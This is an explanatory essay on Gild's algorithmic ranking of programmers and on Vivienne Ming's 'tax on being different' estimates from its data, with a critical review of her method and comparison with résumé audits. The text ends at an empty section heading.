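# Vivienne Ming on hiring algorithms, Gild and the "tax on being different"

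## What did Gild build, and what was Vivienne Ming's part in it?

Vivienne Ming is a theoretical neuroscientist and entrepreneur who works on the use of data in education and hiring. From 2012 to 2014 she was chief scientist at Gild, a San Francisco company that sold software for finding and ranking programmers. She used Gild's data to estimate how much more a person with a disfavoured name or background must do to get the same job as others, and called this the "tax on being different". She later became a critic of automated hiring, and her main example was a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned.

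*Revolutionary Potential*, a 2013 profile from Carnegie Mellon University, where Ming did her doctoral training, describes Gild as a start-up that used machine learning to predict the best candidates for technology jobs. Sheeroy Desai, its chief executive, and Luca Bonmassar, its chief technology officer, founded Gild and had a ranking product on sale by July 2012. Ming joined late that year, refined the algorithms and became their main public advocate.

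Gild's founders and Ming shared a complaint about how technology companies recruited. In *Can You See The Real Me?*, Ming describes firms so afraid of a single bad hire that they would take only "the best". They received too many résumés to read carefully, so they recruited graduates of Stanford and MIT, or bought whole companies for their staff. Benton Institute's *Building a More Diverse Workforce Through Software*, which summarises a joint interview with Ming and Desai, adds that firms also relied on referrals from existing employees. Each of these habits reinforces itself, since people hired from one university or firm refer others from the same place. In a talk to students, reported in MIT Sloan's *Facing down employment discrimination with an algorithm*, Ming said that recruiters give a candidate five seconds and look at the name, the school and the last job.

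### How the scoring worked

Gild seems to have started by testing job applicants. Fortune's *Game on job seekers* (2010) describes a site called GILD, apparently the same firm, which offered more than 25 certification tests in subjects such as Linux and JavaScript. Applicants spent 20 to 40 minutes on each test and collected badges, and those who did better appeared higher on the employer's list. The method could rank only people who had applied and taken the tests.

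The later product dropped that requirement and instead collected work that programmers had already published. Much software is open source, meaning that its authors post the code where anyone may read, copy and alter it. Sites such as GitHub, Google Code and SourceForge keep a record of who wrote what. DuBois (2012), in *How Gild aims to turn tech hiring on its head*, reported that Gild's software scanned this code and ranked programmers by the quality of what they had written.

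Code quality is hard to define, and Gild relied on several indicators. One was simplicity. Desai said that people who solve a problem in relatively few, elegant lines are generally considered good. The software also checked how well the author had documented the code, how many other people used it, and whether a prominent project such as the Linux operating system had accepted it. Simplicity and documentation are features of the code itself, but reuse and acceptance depend on other programmers' choices, and therefore on who had noticed the work and who trusted its author.

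Gild also used data other than code. According to the company's own answers to common questions, cited in Ramel's *Going Social to Rank Coder Skills* (2013), programmers could raise their score by regularly publishing good open-source code and by showing expertise on Stack Overflow and Quora, two sites where users answer one another's questions. Gild expected the top scorers to have mastered a few programming languages and written in a number of others. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, by the law professor Kim (2017), lists further inputs: the websites people frequented, the skills on their LinkedIn profiles, the projects they had worked on and for how long, and whether they used positive or negative language about particular technologies. Education and college major were also inputs, so Gild diluted the traditional credentials but did not remove them.

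The language signal is the least obvious of these, and a tweet reading "Celery is awesome" shows how it can work. Celery is a free tool for the Python programming language that lets a program run slow jobs in the background. People who have never built a large web service rarely have an opinion of it. The tweet contains no code and proves nothing about its author's ability. But if such remarks are more common among programmers whom a company already rates highly than among the rest, a model can raise the score of the next person who posts one. The model uses only this correlation and needs no information about what Celery is.

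A model learns such patterns from examples, called its training data. Somebody has to assemble the examples and decide which people in them count as good, and the model then looks for what distinguishes those people from the rest. Gild combined the results into a rating out of 100, the Gild score. It kept the formula secret, so outsiders could not tell how much the code counted relative to the tweets. In 2013 it charged customers between $450 and $900 a month and said they included Facebook and the software company Red Hat.

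Accounts of the system's size differ. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mind Your Social Presence* reports thousands of bits of information and about 300 larger variables, while MIT Sloan mentions profiles of up to 55,000 data points. The figures probably count different things. A data point would be a single item, such as one post or one file of code, and a variable, such as a person's general attitude to a technology, would summarize many of them. The system may also have grown, since the larger figure comes from a later talk.

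### The hiring of Jade Dominguez

Gild's favourite example was one of its own employees. In the summer of 2012 the company needed a developer who knew Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites in the Ruby language. According to DuBois, it was competing with richer Silicon Valley firms for local programmers, and Desai's team decided to look for someone less well known and more affordable. They used Gild's software to search the Los Angeles area and found Jade Dominguez, who had no formal education after high school and had taught himself to code with free online tools. Gild hired him as a web developer.

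Dominguez's story has clearly been retold many times, and accounts differ on how highly he ranked. DuBois wrote in July 2012 that he was one of the best in the Los Angeles area. Foster (2013), in *Hiring from the Gild*, reported that other programmers had reused his code 1,267 times and that his score was 100, the top of the scale. In her later talk, Ming called him the "second best Ruby developer in Los Angeles". All three accounts can be true, because several people may share a score of 100 and a ranking for Ruby is narrower than a general one.

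The accounts differ more on what Dominguez was doing at the time. In the MIT Sloan account, he was looking for a job in Silicon Valley, where, in Ming's words, his surname and his lack of a degree or known employer would have sent his résumé "into the shredder". But in 2013 Foster quoted Ming as saying, "We found this kid in Los Angeles just kicking around his computer." DuBois also describes a search by Gild and mentions no application by Dominguez. The shredder remark is best read as Ming's view of what a recruiter would have done. That view is plausible, but no recruiter is on record as having rejected him.

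The case shows that a search of public code can find a capable person whom a search by university would miss, but not how often that happens. Gild chose the example, made the hire itself and had a product to sell, and nobody reported how a comparable group of high scorers did in their jobs.

### Who was in the database

DuBois pointed out that Gild's system ranked only people who contributed to open-source platforms, and that plenty of talented programmers did not. An excellent engineer whose employer kept all its code private could have no score. Unpaid public coding also takes spare time, which people with children or a second job have less of. Gild told programmers that a high score could be "a huge asset" to a career. If the score had caught on, open-source work might have become one more credential for candidates to acquire. Desai offered a partial answer, saying that many customers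 still searched LinkedIn and then checked the people they found against Gild's ranking, so the score supplemented their usual process.

Consent was another problem. By July 2012 Gild had ranked more than a million coders, some of whom learned of it only when an interested company called. Desai replied that people could opt out, but that is a weak safeguard if, as DuBois noted, many of them may not have known they were ranked.

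Gild did not track what happened after a customer contacted a programmer, and Desai was not sure how many people had found work through the product. This was the most serious gap for anyone judging the system, because the company could check its score against other people's opinions of a programmer's code but not against how the programmer performed once hired. Nancy Rothbard, a management professor at Wharton, told Knowledge at Wharton that with this type of hiring "experimentation, testing and follow up measurement are likely to matter a lot." Foster, writing nine months after DuBois, thought Gild's method was still mostly an idea, though an interesting one.

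Some defenders of credentials also thought Gild was discarding useful information. The journalist Matt Richtel, who had reported on the company, called its approach "very embryonic" in an interview with GBH (2013), the Boston public broadcaster. He noted that some people see a Harvard degree or a job at Google as evidence of how well someone works with others, which code on a website does not reveal. DuBois had made a similar point in 2012, saying that employers could not learn from the software whether a person was likeable or dependable. Ming described a more ambitious aim to MIT Sloan, saying that Gild tried to assess qualities including creativity, adaptability and skill in personal relationships.

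### The manga site

One of Gild's signals, a liking for a particular Japanese comics (manga) site, became notorious. In late 2013 Don Peck wrote in *The Atlantic* that it was a "solid predictor" of strong coding. Nick (2014), who writes the newsletter *Ask The Headhunter*, quoted the passage along with the company's defence. Gild said that this was one correlation among many and not a causal relationship. Its chief scientist, Ming, added that "the correlation, even if inexplicable, is quite clear."

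Nick found that reply absurd. He argued that reading comics does not improve anyone's code and that the sensible use of the finding would be to send a recruiter to the site to meet programmers. He cited the view of Peter Cappelli, a researcher at Wharton, that nothing predicts performance better than watching someone do an equivalent job. That view counts against Gild's use of the manga signal and tweets, but it supports the part of the score based on a person's published code, because that code is a sample of their work.

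Nick's objection also overlooks that a signal can predict without causing anything. If manga readers in Gild's data did write better code, a model that used this would make somewhat better guesses, at least for as long as the pattern held. The stronger objection is about who bears the errors. If most visitors to the site are men, the points for visiting it go mostly to men, and a woman who codes equally well but doesn't visit misses out. Visiting the site would then be a proxy for sex, meaning a measurable trait that stands in for it, and the effect would remain even if the model's builders deleted sex from the data. Kim gives a clearer example from research on Facebook, in which liking a page called "I Love Being a Mom" was correlated with lower measured intelligence. An employer who screened applicants on that correlation would mostly turn away women.

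How much the manga signal mattered in practice is unknown. As one variable among 300 it may have moved a score very little.

### Past winners as the standard

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil raised a more general worry in *“People analytics” embeds old cultural problems in new mathematical models* (2013), a post on her blog, mathbabe. The post responded to the same *Atlantic* article but used a different start-up, Knack, as its example. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell had a process for choosing which new business ideas to pursue. Knack had the people behind past ideas play a video game, compared their play with how the ideas had fared, and gave Shell a template of the personality to back in future. O'Neil argued that this locked in Shell's old process. If the managers who vetted ideas had favoured a certain kind of arrogance, the model would now favour it too. Modest people with excellent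 ideas would be passed over without any discussion, while the company would believe that its choices had become objective.

Supporters of such models liked to compare them with blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a curtain and which led orchestras to hire many more women. O'Neil thought the comparison badly misleading. Listeners at a blind audition have agreed to judge only the sound, whereas a model trained on past winners scores candidates by how closely they resemble people who won over a room of colleagues. The musical equivalent would be to compare each trombonist with those who already hold first seats, most of them men.

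Gild's measures reflected both the quality of an engineer's work and other people's approval of it. Simplicity of code is close to a measure of the work itself, while reuse, acceptance by a prominent project and standing on Stack Overflow depend more on approval. The results also depend on who supplied the examples of good engineers. If human coders grade the engineers who serve as the standard, the model absorbs those coders' tastes and prejudices along with their expertise. Ming's maxim "let the data speak for itself" does not prevent this, because the data already contain the coders' judgements.

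One reader of O'Neil's post objected that applicants with black-sounding names already get fewer interviews, so a model need only be better than the people it replaces. That is a fair test, and Kim accepts a version of it, arguing that what matters is how the biases an algorithm introduces compare with the human biases it avoids. Nobody outside Gild could make that comparison for its algorithm.

### Kim's legal critique

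Kim cited Gild's stated goal of building machines that "eliminate human bias" as an example of the industry's promises, then asked how American law would deal with a product that fell short of that goal. She calls the problem "classification bias", which means sorting or scoring workers in a way that worsens inequality by race, sex or another protected characteristic, intentionally or not.

Part of the difficulty is that when a good programmer gets a low score, the employer does not hire that person and so never sees the work that would show the model was wrong. Other errors are easier to detect. Customers report a fraud detector's mistakes to their bank, which helps improve it, and an employer who hires a bad programmer because of a high score will find out. Kim thinks market pressure does not help much, since a model can find enough good people to satisfy its buyers while passing over equally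 good people from one group.

The existing legal test fits poorly as well. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment, and under the doctrine of disparate impact it covers neutral-looking practices that fall more heavily on one group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Courts developed that defence for tests that claimed to measure an ability. The makers of a data-mined model choose its variables because they correlate with success at the job, so the model will always be job-related in that sense, even if it relies on something like the manga signal.

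Kim bases her remedy on a different clause of the same law, which forbids employers to "classify" employees or applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of a protected characteristic. On her reading, an employer who relies on a model with biased results should have to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and a correlation alone would not be enough. She would also let model builders keep race and sex in the data, because a model without them can treat a pattern among the majority as if it held for everyone. Employers would have a defence if their hiring process as a whole had no discriminatory result.

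Enforcement would remain hard. Kim gives the example of an employer that uses a biased model to fill 100 posts from 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom are African American, and hires only five of those 200. The result looks wrong, but nobody can say which of the other 195 would have got a job under a fair model, because many fair models are possible and each would choose different people. Unfairness was even harder to detect with Gild, because a programmer with a low score had usually not applied for anything and would never know that a recruiter had looked. Kim also concedes that strong liability rules might lead employers to stop checking their tools for bias, or to stop using data altogether.

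Ming sees that last outcome as a loss, because an employer can use the same data to examine its own process and find bias in human decisions. She used Gild's records in a related way when she compared the careers of programmers named José and Joe.

### Expansion and sale

Ming left Gild in 2014. In April of that year, the company bought Distill's products, which let employers schedule and conduct interviews. Gild (2014) announced that it would combine them with its search tool. A year later, the company was offering a system for every stage of hiring in "all functions and industries", according to insideHPC's *Gild Employes Data Science for Smart End-to-End Hiring Success Platform* (2015).

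This took Gild well beyond the work its method suited best. Programmers leave a large public record of code that others can inspect. Rothbard had warned that algorithmic hiring would be hard to get right in the many jobs where measures of performance are less clear. Sales managers and nurses have no equivalent of GitHub, so their scores would have to rely more on the kind of indirect evidence that drew the most criticism.

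Citadel, an investment firm that then managed more than $26 billion, acquired Gild some time after the 2015 launch, according to *Citadel acquired Gild*, a notice from Motu Novu, which had Gild as a client.

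## What is the "tax on being different", and how did Ming calculate it?

In September 2014 José Zamora, a 32-year-old job seeker in Los Angeles, became widely known for dropping the "s" from his first name. According to WTKR's *Man changes one letter on his resume* (2014), a television station's summary of a BuzzFeed video, Zamora had applied for 50 to 100 jobs a day for months without a reply. When he sent out the same résumé as "Joe", employers began to call and email him.

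*Meet José Zamora, The Man Who Changed His Name To Joe*, a follow-up interview by BuzzFeed News, describes the jobs that Zamora, who was not a programmer, held in shops and sales. He spent six months at a boutique yogurt shop, where his pay rose from $10 to $13 an hour, and he was sure the shop would not have hired him as José. His story suggests that his name affected his chances, but it is one man's recollection, and nobody sent matching applications under the old name in the same weeks.

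Ming heard about Zamora from journalists. In a 2017 interview with the podcast The Will To Change, she recalled a reporter asking her whether such a thing could be true. The question frustrated her because researchers had already run many résumé audits, in which they send employers applications that differ only in a name or a similar signal. Another audit was unlikely to persuade people who distrusted the existing ones.

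Ming also argued, in an essay for HR Magazine, a trade publication for personnel managers, that even if we accept the audits' findings, they don't show what bias costs in the real world. An audit counts replies to applications, but it does not follow José afterwards, when he may go back to university, take a job below his ability or wait years longer for a promotion. Ming wanted to calculate the cost of all this, and she called it a tax so that policymakers would understand it.

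Zamora's story was probably Ming's best example of the tax rather than the source of the idea. She wrote in the essay that her introduction to the tax "started with the story of José Zamora". But Quartz reported in March 2016, in an article that became the World Economic Forum's *This is the cost of not being a straight man*, that she had spent three years on the calculations, so she would have started them in about 2013. In PinkNews' *A scientist has worked out the true cost of being LGBT* (2016), Ming gave a different starting point. She had often heard people say they had to work twice as hard to get where they were, and she wanted to know whether this was literally true.

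Ming also had personal reasons to be curious. She is transgender and transitioned in her thirties. *Transgender Scientist Sees Gender Discrimination from Both Sides* (Lee, 2017) quotes her as saying that "overnight, people just stopped asking me math questions", although her training and work had not changed.

### The comparison of José and Joe

When Ming left Gild, its database held profiles of 122 million people. For the study she selected everyone called José or Joe, leaving out Joseph and other variants. This gave her 151,604 Joes and 103,011 Josés, all of them working professionals in the United States and Canada.

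In simple counts, a José was more likely than a Joe to become an MD, while a Joe was four times as likely to reach the "C-suite", the top executives whose titles begin with "chief". Ming did not treat these counts as evidence of a tax, because they didn't account for how well each person worked. If the Joes were better at their jobs on average, some of their advantage would be deserved.

She therefore limited the comparison to software developers, so that differences between occupations could not distort the result, and compared people whose work was of similar quality, as estimated by Gild's scoring technology. She chose promotion from software engineer to senior software engineer as the career outcome, with each title standing for a range of similar ones. She then calculated each developer's probability of having been promoted.

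More than 7,000 Joes and nearly 5,000 Josés remained. That is a respectable sample, but it is only about one in every 10,000 of the database's 122 million profiles, so the size of the database is a poor guide to how precise the result is. *Inclusive Economies*, a page from Ming's research group Socos Labs, refers to "research on over 100 million working professionals", which describes the pool she drew from. In GLG's short video *Decisions in Hiring*, Ming said she had found people undervalued "across all jobs", but the detailed method in her essay covers only software.

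### Signalling cost

Ming turned a difference in promotion into a cost by using an idea shared by biologists and economists, that a signal can be reliable because it is hard to produce. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and does not help the bird survive. A weak male cannot spare the energy for a large one, so a large tail is fairly reliable evidence that its owner is fit, and peahens can choose by the tail without observing fitness directly.

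Ming compared this with recruiters' use of degrees from famous universities. An employer can see a diploma more easily than a programmer's ability, but a diploma takes years of effort and a great deal of money to earn. The signalling cost is what a person spends on such a credential to show ability to others.

This idea usually explains why able people buy more schooling than less able ones, but Ming applied it to people of equal ability. If employers doubt José more than Joe, José needs more schooling before they rate him as highly as Joe, and the cost of that extra schooling is his tax.

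Ming compared a José and a Joe who, by Gild's estimate, already worked equally well. If the José needed a master's degree to have the same chance of promotion, the degree served to convince his employer and had not made his work any better than Joe's. Controlling for quality of work is essential because a master's degree may teach a programmer something, and an employer who pays for that extra skill is not imposing a tax. "Working extra hard to grow is great," Ming told the students at MIT Sloan, but she objected to people having to work extra hard only to prove who they are.

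### From promotions to years of schooling

Ming's essay contains no equation, but its logic can be reconstructed as a division:

> extra years of schooling needed = promotion gap between the names ÷ rise in promotion chance per year of schooling

The gap here is the difference in the chance of promotion between a Joe and a José with the same schooling and quality of work. The essay does not give the gap Ming found or the value of a year of schooling, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 30 in 100 Joes without a degree become senior engineers, compared with 18 in 100 equally good Josés without one. The gap is 12 percentage points. If each extra year of education raises a José's chance by 2 points, he needs six more years to catch up.

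The tax depends as much on the value of a year of schooling as on the size of the gap. If a year were worth 3 points, José would need four years, and if it were worth 1 point, he would need twelve. The tax is therefore large when employers strongly prefer Joe, but also when they give little credit for schooling, because José then needs many years of it to make up even a modest disadvantage.

Ming found that José needs a master's degree or higher to be as likely to be promoted as a Joe with no degree. She counted this as six additional years of education, which fits four years for a bachelor's degree and two for a master's.

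### From years to dollars

Each of those years costs José tuition and the salary he would have earned as a software engineer. Ming put the total at $500,000 to $1 million over his lifetime. To use invented figures, if tuition is $30,000 a year and the lost salary is $80,000, each year of study costs $110,000 and six years cost $660,000.

Ming also found that female software engineers in America typically need a master's degree to compete equally with men who have a bachelor's. At the same invented prices, the two extra years cost $220,000, which is within her own range of $100,000 to $300,000 for these women.

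Her later figures match even more closely. In a 2022 interview with SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, Ming put the tax at three-quarters of a million dollars for José and about a quarter of a million for women. Dividing the first figure by six years and the second by two gives $125,000 a year in both cases. All these figures are round, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the estimates are mostly years in education multiplied by a yearly price.

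Ming described the tax as including much more than degrees. José's degrees must also come from more prestigious schools, she wrote, and he must work longer, at more prestigious companies, before his opportunities equal Joe's. Often he needs awards or an unusual personal history too. Lee reports that women likewise spend longer in junior jobs. Ming sometimes included these burdens in the total, telling The Will To Change that José's three-quarters of a million dollars went on education, "brand name companies, and fancier awards". Yet in her essay the dollar range follows directly from the six years of tuition and missed earnings, which are enough to produce it. If the other burdens are as heavy as she believed, the full tax would be higher than her figure.

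### Figures for other groups

Ming applied the analysis to women in the East Asian technology industry and found a higher tax than for women in America. These women often needed a PhD to compete for jobs that did not require one. They also advanced more slowly and needed more famous names on their résumés. Recruiters and managers seemed unaware of this. They often told Ming they had hired women without PhDs, until she showed them data to the contrary. Quartz described one government manager who had hired men with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and PhDs in equal proportions for a position in which every woman had a PhD.

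The smallest tax Ming reported was for gay men in Britain. A first name usually reveals a person's sex but not their sexual orientation, and she does not explain in her essay how she identified gay men in the data.

Her figures varied with the occasion:

| Group | Ming's essay in HR Magazine | Quartz (2016), republished by the World Economic Forum | Talk at MIT Sloan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers named José | $500,000 to $1 million | no figure | $750,000 |
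| Women in US technology jobs | $100,000 to $300,000 | $100,000 to $300,000 | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| Women in East Asian technology jobs | $800,000 to $1.2 million | $800,000 to $1.5 million (Hong Kong and Singapore) | no figure |
| Gay men in the UK | $70,000 | £38,000, or $54,000 (England) | £54,000 |

The figures for José and for American women are consistent, since $750,000 is the middle of the range in the essay. The upper limits for East Asia differ by $300,000. PinkNews gives the range of $800,000 to $1.5 million for a lesbian in Hong Kong's technology industry compared with a straight male colleague, whereas Quartz gives the same range for women in general. If being a woman and being gay each carry a tax, a lesbian should pay more than the average woman, so one of the two outlets may have misdescribed the group.

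The best-supported British figure is £38,000. PinkNews quotes Ming giving that number, and Quartz reported it with a conversion to $54,000. The £54,000 from the MIT Sloan talk is probably that dollar amount with the wrong currency sign. The $70,000 in the essay could come from the same mistake, because £54,000 is worth about $70,000 at $1.30 to the pound, close to the exchange rate in the summer of 2016. That is only a guess, and Ming may instead have revised her estimate.

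### Dropping out as a rational choice

Ming used the tax to explain why capable people abandon promising careers. Her essay describes José, a bright teenager in San Jose, California, who leaves school despite living among the wealth of Silicon Valley. She wrote that high-performing students of colour drop out at disturbingly high rates even though they report feeling entirely capable. The tax makes their decision look rational, because José would have to pay more than Joe to get the same reward.

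The invented prices above show the reasoning. Suppose a career in software is worth $600,000 more over a lifetime than the next best option. Joe, who needs no degree, would gain by taking it. José would first have to spend $660,000 on schooling, so he would lose money by following Joe, even if he were the better programmer. Ming compared such a career to climbing Mount Everest. She told PinkNews that anybody may try, but some must climb with "100 pounds of rock on their back". A few of those people still reach the top, and she named Tim Cook, then chief executive of Apple, as an example.

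Ming told SHRM that many of the costs fall early in a career, and that some of the differences disappear later, but many people give up before then. She also said at MIT Sloan that discrimination "comes with compound interest". A late first promotion delays the second, and each raise then starts from a lower salary.

Ming read the shortage of women among senior executives in the same way. Research had found that women consider top positions as attainable as men do, but less desirable. Some people concluded that women are less interested in power, but Ming thought men would also leave if their efforts earned them as little.

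Ming and her colleagues tested the idea with a simulation, which she outlined in The Will To Change. They created an artificial population in which about half the people paid the tax she had estimated for women and about a tenth paid the one for African Americans, then modelled their whole working lives. Ming concluded that a mother who leaves her job, or a black student who turns down a full scholarship to Harvard for a local community college, may be making a rational decision.

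The simulation includes the tax as an assumption, so it can show only that dropping out would make sense for people who face such a tax, not that the tax is why real people drop out. The student who turns down Harvard may have a sick parent at home, for example.

People would also have to know about the tax, or at least sense it, before it could discourage them. Ming's answer was that they look at who already works at a company. If it has no black engineers, black engineers infer that they need not apply, whatever its recruiters say. She told SHRM about a biotech company that had put women in highly visible roles, after which more women with chemistry degrees applied and got jobs there. The example fits her explanation, but it is a single company and she gave no numbers.

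### The loss to the whole economy

Ming called the tax on being different "heat loss in our economy", like the energy an engine wastes, because, unlike the taxes that fund roads and schools, it pays for nothing. She told PinkNews that it may cost the world $4 trillion to $5 trillion a year, roughly 6% of world output at the time. In her essay she wrote that in the United States only the federal government's total tax revenue, $3.2 trillion, rivals it in scale. Neither account explains how she got from the costs for particular groups to a total for the world.

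Adding up everyone's individual tax would overstate the loss to society, because some of what José loses goes to somebody else. If a company promotes Joe instead of an equally good José, José is poorer and Joe is richer, but the senior engineer's work still gets done. Society loses when José spends six years on courses that do not improve his work, since he could have been writing software in that time. It also loses when a less able person gets the post, or when José gives up and his talent goes unused. Ming's argument that everyone pays rests on these losses, which could be very large and still be less than $5 trillion.

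Ming also looked for benefits from inclusion. According to Quartz, she calculated that LGBT entrepreneurs had created 3 million jobs over ten years after moving from less inclusive places, such as Dallas, to more inclusive ones, such as New York. She pointed out that many had moved to places with higher taxes and stricter regulation. Her finding gives cities that want to attract founders a good reason to be inclusive, but it is weaker evidence that inclusion helps the world economy, because some of those founders would have created jobs even if they had stayed.

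## How far can Ming's figures be trusted?

Outsiders cannot check Ming's figures because she does not appear to have published a scientific paper, dataset or description of her statistical model. None of her dollar figures comes with a margin of error. Her fullest account is an essay in HR Magazine, where she called her method "only approximative and not a formal experiment". The World Economic Forum and SHRM articles gave her results without that caveat.

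A biography on Ming's speaking page, *Dr. Vivienne Ming*, lists a July 2016 *Financial Times* article on the tax. It also lists five scientific works, on subjects such as hearing and the recognition of facial expressions, but none on the tax. The *Inclusive Economies* page offers a full study of LGBT company founders, based on a survey of 140 entrepreneurs and data on more than 100,000 founders, but only the essay on the tax.

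Ming also planned a book, "The Tax on Being Different". The biography calls her its author, and GLG described it as upcoming, but it seems not to have been published. Her 2026 book, *Robot-Proof*, has no chapter named after the tax. In *Q&A with Vivienne Ming* (2026), she told the interviewer Deborah Kalb that her current work included a project on forecasting discoveries and another on political pluralism online.

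Without the size of the promotion gap, readers cannot tell how much of the result could be chance. If about a quarter of Ming's 7,000 Joes and 5,000 Josés had become senior engineers, the margin of error on the gap would be roughly 1.6 percentage points either way. That is small compared with a gap of 12 points, but more than half of a gap of 3. The margin would be wider for any one level of schooling, such as developers with no degree, because the comparison would include fewer people.

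### Are the Joes and Josés otherwise alike?

Ming's essay mentions no control for age, birthplace or first language, and a José probably differs from a Joe in all three.

Age is the simplest case. Hispanic Americans are younger on average than white Americans, and a younger engineer has had less time to win a promotion. If the Josés in Gild's data were younger, some of the gap would reflect their age, and the estimated tax would be too high. A foreign degree would have a similar effect. An employer who has never heard of a university in Guadalajara may give little credit for its diploma, so José would appear to need more schooling to win the same promotion. Fluency in English can also affect promotion, and a score based on code would not measure it.

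Whether Ming should have removed all these differences depends on what the tax is supposed to measure. An employer who ignores a good foreign degree is arguably penalising José for being different. But then the figure includes the penalty for being an immigrant as well as the penalty for being named José, and it would not apply to a José who was born and educated in the United States.

"Joe" is also a problem because only some Josephs use the nickname at work. Those who do may be older or work at more informal companies, and it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the estimate. Ming left out the Josephs, who would have provided a useful check. Ethnic bias could hardly explain a gap in promotion between Joes and Josephs, so the size of that gap would have shown how much promotion can differ between two names for other reasons. Some of the Joes may also have been born José, as Zamora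 was. If employers react to ethnicity and not just to the name, these men would lower the average for Joes and make the tax look too small.

### Was the measure of quality fair?

Ming's comparison depends on Gild's estimate of how well each person worked. If the Gild score underrated women or Josés, a José with the same score as a Joe would be the better programmer. He would deserve promotion more often, so a comparison at equal scores would understate the bias against him.

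There is some evidence of this problem for women. Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2025), in *Quantifying behavior-based gender discrimination on collaborative platforms*, studied GitHub records from 2009 to 2016, which includes Ming's years at Gild. They inferred each user's sex from names and email addresses, then trained a model to predict it from behaviour alone, such as the programming languages users worked in and how many other users they followed. The model's output, which they called "femaleness", runs from 0 for the most male-typical behaviour to 1 for the most female-typical. Writing software for iPhones, for example, was typical of men.

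They then compared 10,000 women with 10,000 men, adjusting for activity, field and years on the site. Women's projects had a 6% disadvantage in stars, which users award to projects they like. About 90% of that disadvantage was associated with female-typical behaviour, and men who behaved the same way were also at a disadvantage. On Behance, a site where designers show their work, the disadvantage was 37%.

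Vásárhelyi and Vedres call this discrimination, but they did not measure the quality of anyone's code, so they cannot rule out that some of the difference was deserved. The disadvantage they found on GitHub is small. Their results suggest that Ming's figure for women may be slightly too low, but they did not study ethnicity, so extending that to her figure for José would be a guess.

A score based on code alone may be fairer. In *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2025) examined 60,000 practice interviews in which programmers solved problems over live video and then rated each other. Women's code received ratings 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, a modest gap that remained after the researchers controlled for an automated test of whether the code worked. The gap was wider when the pair had talked for longer. Computer science students then rated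 a sample of code from the site without meeting the programmers, and the gap disappeared, whether the students saw a first name or only initials.

This is mildly reassuring about the part of Gild's score that came from reading code. It also suggests that bias is stronger where people deal with each other in person, as they do before most promotions.

Other faults in the score would make Ming's estimate of the tax too high. According to the World Economic Forum, she built models of "how good people were at jobs they never had", so her measure of quality was itself a prediction. If the Joes were somewhat better engineers on average, perhaps because they had more experience, and the score captured only part of that difference, the rest would look like bias.

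Schooling may also have entered the calculation twice, since education was one of the inputs to Gild's system. If education raised the score, then of two people with equal scores, the one with the degree would tend to write weaker code. The calculation would then understate how much degrees help with promotion, and so overstate how many José needs. Ming wrote that the technology predicted "quality of work (as opposed to quality of CV)", so she may have removed education from the score first.

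### From a gap to a sum of money

The tax also depends on the value of a year of schooling, so even a perfectly measured gap can produce very different sums. With an invented gap of 3 percentage points, José needs six more years of schooling if each adds 0.5 points, but only two if each adds 1.5. At the earlier invented price of $110,000 a year, the tax is $660,000 in the first case and $220,000 in the second.

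Those two sums are close to Ming's figures for José and for American women. Her results therefore do not show that José faces three times as much bias as a woman does. The same gap would produce both figures if employers gave women more credit for each year of schooling.

Degrees also come in large steps. A José who falls just short of Joe with a bachelor's degree has to get a master's, and the method counts two full years even if a few months of study would have closed the gap. This makes the estimate too high.

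The most important problem is that the tax measures what José would have to spend to close the gap, which can be far more than the gap costs him. If a senior title is worth an extra $30,000 a year for 20 years, or $600,000, a José whose chance of getting it is 3 percentage points lower loses $18,000 on average. With a gap of 12 points, he loses $72,000. He would be foolish to spend $660,000 on schooling to get that back, and most people in his position would accept the lower odds.

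This also weakens Ming's explanation of why talented people drop out. If a software career is worth $600,000 more to José than his next best option, an expected loss of $72,000 is unjust but should not deter him. Her argument is stronger if bias recurs at each application, promotion and pay rise, because the losses then add up over a career. They might reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Ming's calculation covers only one promotion, so it cannot establish that.

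Finally, a master's degree has benefits besides persuading employers who doubt José. It can lead to jobs at better-paying companies and to useful contacts, and some people earn a salary while studying part-time. Subtracting these benefits from the cost of the degree would lower the tax.

Most of these corrections would reduce Ming's figures. The main exceptions are correcting for a score that underrates the people she studied and adding the burdens she described but did not price.

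### What résumé audits have found

Résumé audits avoid many of these difficulties, because assigning the names at random makes age, schooling and ability the same on average for every group.

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known audit in 2004. Carolina Population Center's *Hiring pressures to diversify influencing patterns of discrimination in unexpected ways* recounts how they answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Much as Ming does, they also converted the gap into another measure, estimating that a white name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. That figure is large partly because extra experience raised callbacks only slightly, and Ming's tax is sensitive in the same way.

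A later, larger study found a smaller average penalty. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 84,000 applications for 11,000 jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. In their 2022 results, a distinctively black name reduced the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points, or roughly a tenth.

The most useful source on Latino names is a 2017 meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues, which pooled 28 American field experiments on hiring. White applicants received 24% more callbacks than equally qualified Latinos. At that rate, a José would have to send 62 applications to get as many callbacks as a Joe who sends 50. That is an unfair burden, but a much lighter one than Zamora described.

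Unlike these audits, *Hiring Discrimination Under Pressures to Diversify* (Weisshaar, Chavez and Hutt, 2024) focused on software. The researchers sent more than 11,000 fictitious résumés to advertisements for software engineers in the 40 largest American metropolitan areas. For junior jobs, black men received 33.5% fewer callbacks than white men, black women 25.9% fewer and white women 16.8% fewer. For senior jobs, white men had no advantage, and white women did better than any other group. Recruiters told the researchers that they valued women and black applicants for their contribution to diversity, and that these applicants were scarcest at senior level.

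Ming studied the step from engineer to senior engineer, and this audit found that bias against outside applicants disappears at that step. Both results can be right, because a company may welcome a senior woman from elsewhere and still overlook the women it already employs. Pressure to diversify may also have grown after Ming left Gild in 2014. The audit fits her remark to SHRM that some differences fade later in a career, but it included no Latino names, so it cannot test her claim about José.

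Ming's objection that audits stop at the employer's reply still holds. They don't measure any later stage, including the interview, where Amer and colleagues found their gap.

### Measured gaps in promotion and pay

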